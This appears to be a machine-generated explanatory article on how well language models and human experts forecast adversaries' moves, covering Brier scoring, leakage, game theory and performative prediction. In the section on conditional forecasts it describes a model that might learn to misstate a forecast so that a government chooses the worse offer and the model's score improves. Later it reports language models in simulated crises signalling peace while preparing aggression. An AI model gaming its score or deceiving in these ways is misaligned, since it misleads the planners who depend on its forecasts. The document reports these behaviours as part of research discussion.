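# How Well Language Models Predict Adversaries, and How Their Forecasts Influence Planners

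## What is being predicted and how forecasts are scored

Adversary forecasting means estimating what an opposing government or armed force will do next and how likely each possibility is. One example is forecasting whether China will invade, blockade or attack the main island of Taiwan within the next six months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024) covered this question on a crowd-forecasting platform that has since closed. Military staffs, intelligence analysts and foreign ministries have long answered such questions by judgement. Some now also put them to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and use the same models to draft scenarios and plans.

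Suppose a model's answer is 3%. We can judge how good that forecast is by comparing it with what human experts would say and with how often such things have happened before. We also need to know how seeing the number affects the planner, meaning the staff officer, analyst or official who prepares options for a decision-maker. The forecasts are meant to have influence, since RAND (2025) described the platform's purpose as informing policy decisions. That influence needs separate evidence from accuracy, because an accurate 3% could lead a staff to drop the blockade from its planning altogether, while a badly wrong figure might do no harm if nobody believed it.

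### Counts, decisions and replies

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* observes that policymakers often want to know the adversary's next move, but that question is too loose for anyone to score the answer. A scorable question needs observable criteria and a deadline, and adding them changes what is being predicted. In the RAND version, a failed landing or a failed blockade counts, a missile counts only if it hits something on the main island, and cyberattacks do not count. Ship inspections that slowed trade without cutting the island off would probably resolve as "no", though a planner would care about them a great deal. Many official judgements are too vague to score. In The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), US officials call an invasion before 2028 "unlikely", which could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance.

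People also use "predicting an adversary" for three different jobs.

Event counts, such as the number of attacks next month, are the easiest to test. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that automatically generates such questions from a conflict database called ACLED, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the original bank. Long records of past counts make it easy to compute a base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. A forecaster can also do well on count questions by assuming that next month will resemble this one.

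A decision is a choice by an identifiable government. For example, Beijing's most forceful step over the next six months might be a blockade, the seizure of an outlying island, a large exercise or nothing out of the ordinary, and a forecaster has to give the four outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%. There are few comparable cases and people disagree about which ones to count, so estimating the base rate requires judgement.

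A forecast can also be about a reply, meaning an adversary's move that depends on what the planner's side does. A planner deciding whether to send a carrier group wants the chance of a blockade if it sails and the chance if it stays in port. Only one of those forecasts can be tested, because the group will either sail or stay. The RAND question averages over whatever Washington and Taipei do in the meantime, so even a perfect answer to it would not show which American move makes a blockade less likely. A strategic adversary, who takes the forecaster's side into account when choosing, may also change course because of the forecast. Good scores on forecasts of counts are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict decisions, and even weaker evidence that it can predict replies.

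### Scoring a probability

Take a border on which attacks occurred in 5 of 100 comparable months. The base rate *b* is 5%. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, the usual benchmark for an uninformed forecast. If an event occurs in 5 of 100 months, a forecaster who says 5% every month scores (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0475, and one who says 20% every month scores (5 × 0.80² + 95 × 0.20²) / 100 = 0.070. The second forecaster scores far better than 0.25 despite overstating the risk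 fourfold and giving no information about which months are more dangerous.

The skill score corrects for this by comparing a forecaster with a person who always states the base rate, and whose own Brier score is b(1 − b):

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score / b(1 − b))

For the forecaster who always says 20%, this is 1 − 0.070/0.0475, or about −0.47, which means 47% more error than always forecasting the base rate.

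| Forecast for each of the 100 months | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every month | 0.2500 | −4.26 |
| 20% every month | 0.0700 | −0.47 |
| 0% every month | 0.0500 | −0.05 |
| 5% every month (the base rate) | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 40% in ten months that contain four of the attacks, 1% in the other 90 | 0.0339 | +0.29 |

Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, as NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, also warns. A model that scores 0.07 on coups and 0.15 on close elections may well be predicting coups worse than the base rate would, and elections rather well. ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index adjusted for difficulty, which runs from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI explains that 50% on this scale marks an uninformed guess, which is much easier to beat than the base rate when events are rare.

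Two different virtues go into a good Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all events given 20%, about one in five should occur. To measure it, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability and compare each group's forecast p_k with the share f_k that came true, weighting by the group's size n_k:

Calibration error = Σ (n_k/N) × (p_k − f_k)²

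The forecaster who always says 20% has a calibration error of (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, which is the difference between 0.070 and 0.0475. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on scoring theory, splits the Brier score in general into calibration error plus "refinement", the variation in outcomes within each group of forecasts.

Discrimination is the tendency to give higher probabilities when the event is coming than when it is not, roughly as JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of weather researchers, defines it. One simple measure is:

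Discrimination = average p before events − average p before non-events

A forecaster who always gives the same probability scores zero. The forecaster in the last row of the table averages 32% before attacks and 3% before quiet months, a difference of 0.29.

A forecaster can have perfect calibration but no discrimination, which makes the forecasts nearly useless to planners because they give no warning. A better-calibrated forecast can even be less useful than a worse-calibrated one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The observer's forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners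 won and the observer gave each of them 10%. The Brier score, for which lower is better, does improve, from 0.0099 to about 0.0085.

However, the Brier score can favour ruling out an event over overestimating its chance. *The problem with the Brier score* points out that when the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better score than one of 25%. In the table, too, ruling out attacks entirely scores better than saying 20%. For a defence planner, the confident zero is probably the more dangerous mistake. The logarithmic score, which averages the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalises that mistake more heavily, because a single attack after a forecast of 0% makes the score infinitely bad. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration.

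### Why rare events need many questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd's final forecast for the Taiwan question was 0.33% in the October 2023 round, 0.50% in another round and 0% in a third. The final forecast of 149 forecasters was 1% on a related question, *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022). No seizure, blockade or invasion followed, so all of these forecasts have nearly perfect Brier scores.

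Ten half-years without the event show very little about calibration. If the true chance were 2% per half-year, ten in a row would still pass without it 82% of the time. Ruling out a 2% chance at 95% confidence would take about 150 such half-years in a row, or 75 years. Asking the question more often does not help much, because neighbouring rounds largely share one outcome. The October 2023 round, for example, accepted forecasts for one month and looked six months ahead.

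Even the 100 months in the border example provide little evidence. If the true chance of an attack is 5% every month, and the months are independent, the number of months with an attack will be between one and nine about 97% of the time. Such a record makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster who always says 5% is better than one who always says 8%. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, found that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred forecasts with known outcomes to establish that a forecaster has any skill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that with few cases, even someone who knew the true probabilities could by chance score worse than a constant forecast of the observed base rate.

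The practical solution is to pool many different questions, but a pooled score hides how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions on events with a 5% base rate, where a lower score is better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips averages 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, even though the first forecaster would be more useful for warning of attacks.

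### How a language model produces a probability

The simplest method is to give the model the question, the resolution criteria and the date, and tell it to end its answer with a number. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places this at one end of a range. At the other end, a program runs the model in a loop, searching for news, adding what it finds to the prompt and perhaps running a calculation, until the model gives a final figure.

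Serious systems then repeat the process and combine the results. The one in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro up to ten steps with web search, runs five trials, averages them and applies a statistical correction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) adds a supervising model that looks into disagreements between the runs. Its statistical correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which moves forecasts away from 50%. With the paper's preferred constant of about 1.73, a raw forecast of 20% becomes roughly 8%, and one of 80% becomes roughly 92%.

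Averaging helps because single runs are noisy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the mean of ten runs of GPT-5.1 with search had a Brier score of 0.142, against 0.152 for one run. Inconsistency between the answers to a question and to its exact opposite fell by 76%. A planner who types a question into a chat window gets the result of a single run, without the averaging or the correction, so published scores for elaborate systems may overstate the accuracy of the forecast that planner sees.

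The quickest way to test a model is on questions whose answers are already known, but the model may have learned those answers from its training data, which runs up to a date called the training cutoff. This problem is called training-data leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data stopped in September 2024. On questions too recent for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. Across nine models, an instruction to ignore everything after a given date closed only 48% of the gap between old and new questions, and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly.

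It is harder to tell how much of such a gap comes from memory, because models also have richer background information about the months near their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that scores alone cannot separate the effect of this information from that of remembered answers. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on older questions, even though every question had resolved after the models' cutoffs. They also show, under a simple model of leakage, that even slight leakage is enough to make a test unreliable. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway towards the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter.

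Search can also leak information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, which makes sense only in light of the pandemic. Live search can also turn up betting odds on the question being tested, and a model that finds them may match the crowd's forecast by copying it.

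The cleanest remedy is to ask only about things that have not happened yet, as Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to do. The best systems now score about level on this benchmark with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

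### What a forecast can do to its reader

Four terms cover most of the worries about influence. Anchoring is adjusting too little from a number or idea seen first, as when a planner reads 20%, looks at evidence that supports 5%, and settles on 15%. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is at least as good as the alternative. Option narrowing is a drop in the number or variety of possibilities considered before a decision. For example, a staff has narrowed its options if it was weighing six Chinese courses of action, read a model's scenario, and then developed only two, even if those two are sensible.

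Moving towards a forecast is not in itself a sign of any of these. Suppose the true chance of a blockade is 5%, the planner's own estimate is 30% and the model's is 10%. The planner's expected Brier score exceeds the best attainable by (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625. Moving halfway to the model's estimate, to 20%, cuts that excess to 0.0225, and moving all the way cuts it to 0.0025, so the mistake here would be to move too little. If the model's estimate had been 60%, moving halfway would have raised the excess to 0.16. Researchers record the size of the move as the weight on advice, but to judge whether the planner was right to move, they also need to know how good the advice was.

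fp21 describes an experiment in which people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's high-quality advice, and ended up less accurate than the non-experts. In two other studies it reviews, the average of a statistical forecast and an expert's adjusted version of it was more accurate than either one alone.

However, averaging forecasts works best when their errors differ. Xu and colleagues note that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who duplicates the group's existing forecasts. If ten officers all move towards the same model's forecast, each may become more accurate while their average improves much less, because they share the model's errors. Planners can also become more accurate while considering fewer options. A planner whose estimate of a blockade improves from 30% to 10% may have stopped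 thinking about the outlying islands, and an experiment that records only the blockade estimate would miss this.

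## Why an opponent who responds is hard to predict

An opponent can act at random, drop a plan when a warning leads to new defences, or plant false evidence, whereas a hurricane takes the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it. Each of these tactics would limit the accuracy of even a forecaster who reasoned perfectly, so better language models cannot remove the problem entirely. The size of the problem depends on how opponents behave in practice.

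### Acting at random

Suppose a defender decides each night whether to guard a border post, and an attacker decides whether to raid it. Guarding the post stops any raid, but the defender loses 1 point by doing so. If the attacker raids an unguarded post, the defender loses 10 points and the attacker gains 10. If the attacker raids a guarded post, the attacker loses 5. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

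| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Defender −1, attacker −5 | Defender −1, attacker 0 |
| No guard | Defender −10, attacker +10 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

Neither side can safely stick to a fixed habit. An attacker who came every night would meet a guard every night and would be better off stopping. Once the attacks stopped, the defender would send the guards home to save money, and attacking would become worthwhile again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard solution to such games, which is for each side to randomise at the rate that makes the other side's two choices equally good.

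If the attacker attacks with probability p, guarding costs the defender 1 and leaving the post empty costs 10p on average. The two are equal when:

10p = 1, so p = 10%

If the defender guards with probability g, attacking earns the attacker −5g + 10(1 − g) on average, and staying at home earns 0. These are equal when:

10 − 15g = 0, so g = 2/3

These rates form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Attacks come on one night in ten and succeed on one night in thirty.

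A forecaster who knows all of this but not tonight's choice can do no better than forecast 10% every night, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Any other forecast would add calibration error. Someone who knew only the base rate would get the same score, so the best achievable skill score is zero. A skill score near zero therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because the opponent's choices may have no pattern that a forecaster could use.

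In equilibrium, the attacker's motives are also a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. If the attacker's prize doubles to 20, attacks still come on 10% of nights, but the defender guards 80% of the time instead of 67%. If the cost of guarding doubles, attacks double to 20% of nights, although the attacker wants the post no more than before. An analyst who studied only the attacker would therefore mispredict the attack rate in both cases.

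In this game, the defender can make the attacker predictable by giving up some freedom, without needing a better forecast. Suppose the defender could make a binding promise to guard on a random 70% of nights. An attack would then lose the attacker 0.5 on average, so a rational attacker would not attack, and the defender would pay 0.7 a night instead of 1. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits. It shows that if the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The promise has to be binding because a defender who expects no attacks is tempted to stop paying for guards. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, summarises the economist Thomas Schelling as arguing that credible deterrence depends partly on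 constraining one's own future options.

### Warnings that stop the attack

Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, judges in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that even a 10% estimate of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the US to disperse its fleet in early December 1941. In a foreword reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling wrote that he thought Japan would have called off the attack if the target had not been there. If both are right, a 90% forecast would have prevented the attack and so received a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

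A longer record would not fix this. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 warnings, each correctly giving a 60% chance of attack if the staff does nothing. When the staff strengthens its defences, the chance falls to 10%.

| What the staff does | Attacks after 100 warnings | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every warning | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Acts on half of them | 35 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
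| Acts on all of them | 10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The forecaster looks worse as the warnings prevent more attacks. A rival forecaster who said 10% every time would score 0.09 in the bottom row and seem far better, but a staff that trusted those forecasts and did nothing would have suffered 60 attacks.

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), a paper on why intelligence failures are inevitable, quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that a warning succeeds through "the falsification of its predictions" when it makes the attacker cancel. Betts also describes the harm done by an apparent false alarm. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked.

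In 2013, historians were still arguing about whether the May 1973 warning was wrong or had led Israel to prevent the attack. Many people in Israel and the West came to believe that Israel's response, including a partial mobilisation of reserves, had deterred an attack. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this using the minutes of government and general staff meetings. According to the article, Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, and they called up the reserves for an Independence Day parade. The minutes are better evidence of what Israeli leaders believed than later memoirs, but the article's case about Egyptian intentions rests partly on memoirs.

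A warning can also look false because the attacker postponed. Hitler repeatedly put off his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute, and Grabo judges that the warnings were valid when analysts issued them. If an attack doesn't come on the predicted date, that is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster misunderstood the opponent. By 10 May 1940, when Germany attacked, the French and Dutch had heard so many warnings that they did not alert their forces.

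Machine learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as prediction that can change what it predicts. Such a prediction can prevent the outcome it forecasts or help cause it. Drivers may avoid a road because a forecast warned of heavy traffic there, while a mobilisation based on a forecast of war can, as Grabo notes, provoke a pre-emptive strike that would not otherwise have happened.

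The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, that a forecast can allow for its own effect if the reaction to it is continuous. For example, suppose the chance of attack is 60% when the published forecast is 0%, and falls steadily to 10% as the forecast rises to 100%. A forecast of 40% then produces a 40% chance of attack, so it is correct.

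If the reaction to a forecast is abrupt, no forecast may be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows this with a Covid-19 example, and the same can happen with a military forecast. A government might mobilise only when the forecast probability of an attack exceeds 50%. If mobilising always prevents the attack and not mobilising always leads to one, a forecast above 50% results in no attack, while a forecast of 50% or less results in a certain attack.

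*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can nevertheless always find predictions that are calibrated over many cases. In the mobilisation example, a forecaster could do this by alternating between 49% and 51%, since attacks would follow about half of these forecasts, but each forecast would still be badly wrong. The paper also warns that calibrated predictions are not always desirable. In the continuous example, the accurate forecast of 40% leads to four times as many attacks as a greatly exaggerated forecast of 100%, at least until the government stops believing the exaggerated forecasts.

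### Forecasting each option separately

The better solution is to stop giving one number and give one for each thing the planner might do, such as a 60% chance of attack without reinforcements and 10% with them. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer whatever the forecaster says, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the planner's choice. (The condition would fail if the opponent obtained the forecast and reacted to it directly.)

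Conditional forecasts are much harder to score, partly because the rejected option never gets tested, as with the carrier group. Boeken and colleagues give an example of another problem, in which honesty worsens the forecaster's expected score. In a diplomatic version of it, a government can make one of two offers and picks the one with the higher forecast chance of acceptance. The true chances are 50% for offer A and 25% for offer B. If the forecaster is honest, the government chooses A and the forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts A at 20%, the government chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The government makes the worse offer and never finds out that the forecast for A was wrong. A human would have to do this on purpose, but a language model might learn to do it without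 anyone intending it if it were trained to improve its Brier score on decisions it had influenced.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. They suggest rewarding the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out, which removes the incentive to steer towards the worse offer but requires everyone to agree on what counts as a good outcome. Another of their methods estimates the error from repeated cases and needs at least two observations of each action that occurs. Neither method is easy to apply to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Past crises are a poor substitute for these tests, since governments tend to send reinforcements when an attack already looks likely. Attacks could therefore be more common after reinforcements even if every reinforcement made an attack less likely.

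### Evidence the opponent selects

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an opponent is about to attack, and its defence ministry then announces that the troops at the border are on exercise. If such announcements come before 90% of real exercises and only 30% of attacks, the chance of attack falls to about 8%. In the border game, guarding is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10%, so the defender would leave the post empty.

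But suppose the opponent knows how the forecaster reasons, and makes the announcement before 90% of attacks as well. The announcement then carries no information, and the right forecast is still 20%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the change will say 8%, and collecting more information makes the forecast worse, since a second planted report that seems independent will lower it to about 3%. Grabo describes a related problem that can arise without deception, when reports that seem to come from separate sources all have the same origin. This would happen to a language model with web search whenever dozens of news articles repeated the same official statement.

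Deception works best when it supports something the target already believes. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) concludes from psychological experiments and historical cases that such deceptions seldom fail, because people explain away the contrary evidence. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of its double agents so that the others would look more trustworthy to the Germans. The Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he behaved.

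Egypt and Syria used the same principle in 1973. According to an Israeli military investigation that BESA Center (2020) describes, they knew that Israel placed great weight on how deterred the Arab states were, and they supplied plenty of false information about their fear of Israel. Israeli intelligence was therefore testing its main assumption against evidence that its enemies had chosen to fit that assumption.

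Heuer adds that an opponent can deliberately provoke alerts when it plans no attack, so that watch officers distrust the next one. He also found that people overlook missing evidence, and recommends asking what signs an attack would produce, whether anyone could see them, and therefore what their absence means. Almost any evidence can fit a theory of deception, so treating everything as a trick does not solve the problem. Language models can also deceive, as those in Payne's simulated crises did when they signalled peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive moves.

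Even genuine evidence can mislead a planner who has the wrong possibilities in mind. According to Stanford University Press's summary of *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack, signs of it were lost among others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. In his foreword, Schelling blames poor strategic analysis more than poor warning, saying that the US was too busy thinking through "obvious" Japanese moves to hedge against the one Japan made. Option narrowing can thus cause a failure of prediction as well as result from one.

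Both sides can also misread each other. Wohlstetter noted that an opponent's willingness to take risks depends on how large it thinks the risks are, and therefore on how it views the other side. Washington underestimated the risks that Japan would take in 1941 and Khrushchev in 1962, and Japan and Khrushchev both underestimated how willing the US was to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that such misperceptions can turn a fairly harmless situation into a spiral of hostility. A forecaster may therefore have to predict a decision that the opponent bases on a mistake.

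### How well real opponents randomise

The border game assumes that both sides calculate perfectly and leave no pattern. Professional tennis is a good place to test this assumption, because servers choose about 100 times a match whether to serve wide, at the body or down the middle, and the returner has under half a second to react. If a server is randomising correctly, each direction should win equally often, since otherwise the server could win more points by using the best one more.

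Tests of equilibrium theory on tennis serves have had mixed results. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that win rates fitted the theory very closely for men and less closely for women. But *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) rejected the prediction that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the whole service game, and estimated that most elite servers could win significantly more often by choosing differently. Researchers also disagree about whether players switch serve direction too often, which returners could exploit.

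It is hard to tell whether a player is predictable, because a forecaster can beat blind guessing just by knowing the player's favourite choice. In *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, Zhu and Naikar (2026) predicted first serves with an average accuracy of about 49% for men and 44% for women, compared with the 33% expected from blind guessing among three directions. Someone who always guesses "wide" will be right half the time about a player who serves wide on a random half of points. For Dominic Thiem, three different methods each scored 55% on one side of the court and 58% on the other, as we would expect if all three had only learned his favourite direction.

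Governments probably randomise less well than tennis players. They have doctrines, supply lines and rivalries between departments, and an invasion takes far more preparation than a serve. Grabo observes that states rarely try to hide their long-range objectives, and that a sudden build-up well beyond defensive needs often means they intend to use force. Timing is much easier to conceal or change. Announcing an exercise or offering talks on the eve of an attack has often been enough to achieve surprise. The limit from the border game therefore applies more to predicting which night a raid will happen than to predicting whether a government wants the territory.

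An opponent may also go ahead with a plan that others can predict. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the former head of a corporate intelligence team recalls that it predicted the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within 24 hours. One success recounted by the team's own leader is little evidence of how often such forecasts work, but it does show that a large operation can go ahead after outsiders have predicted it.

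Even a weak habit can be valuable to a planner. At the border post, for example, the attacker might still come on 10% of nights overall, but on 18% of dark nights and 2% of moonlit ones, with the two kinds of night equally common. A forecaster who notices this gets a Brier score of about 0.084 instead of 0.09, a skill score of only 7%. Yet the defender can now guard only on dark nights, which cuts the average cost from 1 to 0.6 a night until the attacker notices the pattern.

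## How well human experts predict adversaries

Human experts' accuracy has differed widely between studies, probably in large part because they were asked to predict different things. When researchers described real conflicts and asked experts what the parties went on to decide, the experts were right about a third of the time, little better than guessing. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit did much better: in 94% of their forecasts, they gave a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that didn't. A language model described as "as good as the experts" could therefore be little better than guessing or usually right, depending on which experts and questions were used for the comparison.

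### Eight real conflicts

Kesten Green of Monash University and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School wrote descriptions of eight conflicts, each with a list of three to six decisions that the parties might have made. The only military confrontation was a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, which they disguised so that people wouldn't remember the outcome, the human equivalent of training-data leakage. The other cases included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid and football players' demand for a larger share of ticket income.

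*The Ombudsman*, a 2007 study by Green and Armstrong, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts were right 32% of the time and the novices, who were undergraduates, 29%, according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a release from the study's publisher, INFORMS. Random picks would have been right 28% of the time. With only 106 forecasts, luck could easily explain the experts' four-point lead over chance. Long experience didn't help, since experts with less than five years of it were right 36% of the time and the rest 29%.

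Green and Armstrong measured confidence by asking the experts how likely they would have been to change their answers if they had spent longer on them. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and the 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that confident experts are worse. But the result gives planners no reason to give more weight to experts who sound sure.

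The researchers also tried to help novices by asking them to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each decision. Forecasts based on these frequencies were no more accurate than those made by choosing the decision that seemed most likely. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the novices had no record of past cases from which to calculate a base rate.

### Analogies and acting out

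*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) found that game theorists forecast conflicts about as accurately as students using their own judgement. Some critics suspected that the conflicts in earlier research had put game theorists at a disadvantage, so the study used five of those conflicts and added three of types that game theorists preferred. Across the eight, 23 game theorists made 102 forecasts and were right 31% of the time, compared with 32% for the students.

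Two other methods, structured analogies and simulated interaction, did better. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts listed similar past situations, rated how close each was to the present one, and matched each outcome to a possible decision. An administrator then derived the forecast from these ratings, so experts could not drop an analogy because they disliked the forecast it implied. In simulated interaction, students act out the dispute in the roles of the parties, and the decision they reach is the forecast.

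| Method | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Students, unaided judgement | 29–32% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Experts, unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Students, simulated interaction | 62% |

Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. But this group included only experts who had something relevant to recall, so pressing other experts for a second analogy might not help them as much.

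Accuracy varied widely around these averages from one conflict to another. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) gives results for the first six. Unaided students were right 68% of the time about the nurses' dispute, but only 5% of the time about a manufacturer's plan for distributing its products through retailers. Random guessing would have been correct about a third of the time on the distribution case, so most students must have shared a mistaken expectation, and asking more of them would not have helped. Students who acted out that dispute were right 75% of the time.

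Green and Armstrong's explanation is that parties in a conflict act and react many times, and change as they do, which is too much for one person to work through mentally. Acting out the conflict produces the sequence of replies without anyone having to foresee it. However, one of the first six cases involved no interaction between parties, and role players still did much better on it than unaided students (76% against 34%), although game theorists did better still. So playing a role may also help for another reason, such as making people feel the pressures on the decision-maker. Just imagining the other side's position does not seem to be enough. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) recommend having groups act out the situation instead, which predicted 60% of decisions across nine conflicts.

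Repeating a role play several times also gives a rough probability of each outcome. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which unaided judges put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12%, compared with 42% from role playing. The parties did cancel, though one case isn't enough to establish that 42% was the better estimate. A negotiator who saw the higher estimate would still have had more reason to prepare for a cancellation.

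### How far to trust the conflict tests

The most serious weakness is the small number of conflicts. The 105 simulations in Green's study were repeated attempts to predict only eight outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence about the next conflict than 105 different cases would be. Armstrong calculated that if role playing and game theory were equally accurate, there would be a 3% chance of results like those in the first six cases. When he excluded the case without interaction and then dropped each of the other five in turn, role playing still made 42% to 54% fewer errors than game theory.

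The choice of cases could also have biased the results. Researchers may find a conflict interesting because it ended surprisingly, and such cases make ordinary judgement seem less accurate than it is. Armstrong replied that role playing cut errors by about half in both the three easiest and the three hardest cases. This is a fair defence of the comparison between methods, but a human benchmark would need experts' accuracy on conflicts drawn at random, which could be higher than the 32% they scored on these.

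Someone also has to decide which of the listed decisions matches what really happened, and a near miss counts as a complete failure. Green checked this by rating how useful each forecast would have been, and the comparison between methods came out the same. Another limitation is that the list made the task easier by always giving forecasters a manageable set of possibilities, which a planner would have to come up with first.

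Finally, the researchers were testing a method they already favoured. Armstrong had written a handbook chapter on role playing as a way to forecast decisions before he defended Green's results. He argued that participants mostly want to look good, not to please the experimenter, but he also asked researchers who believed in game theory to repeat the work. His requests to game theorists for suitable cases had gone unanswered. The large gap between acting out and unaided judgement is promising evidence, but it needs testing by people with no stake in the answer, and on more military cases. (Researchers have since tried having language models act out the parties.)

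### Tetlock's experts and tournaments

Forecasts of real future events avoid the problem of hand-picked past conflicts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, and published the results in 2005. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that specialists in that study struggled to outperform experts from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But Tetlock and colleagues object to the popular version of this finding, in which experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

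A small part of that project involved much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The skill scores in the table are calculated from the study's Brier scores and the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate.

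| Forecasters | Brier score | Always stating the base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists on proliferation | 0.034 | 0.078 | +0.56 |
| Other forecasters on proliferation | 0.057 | 0.076 | +0.25 |
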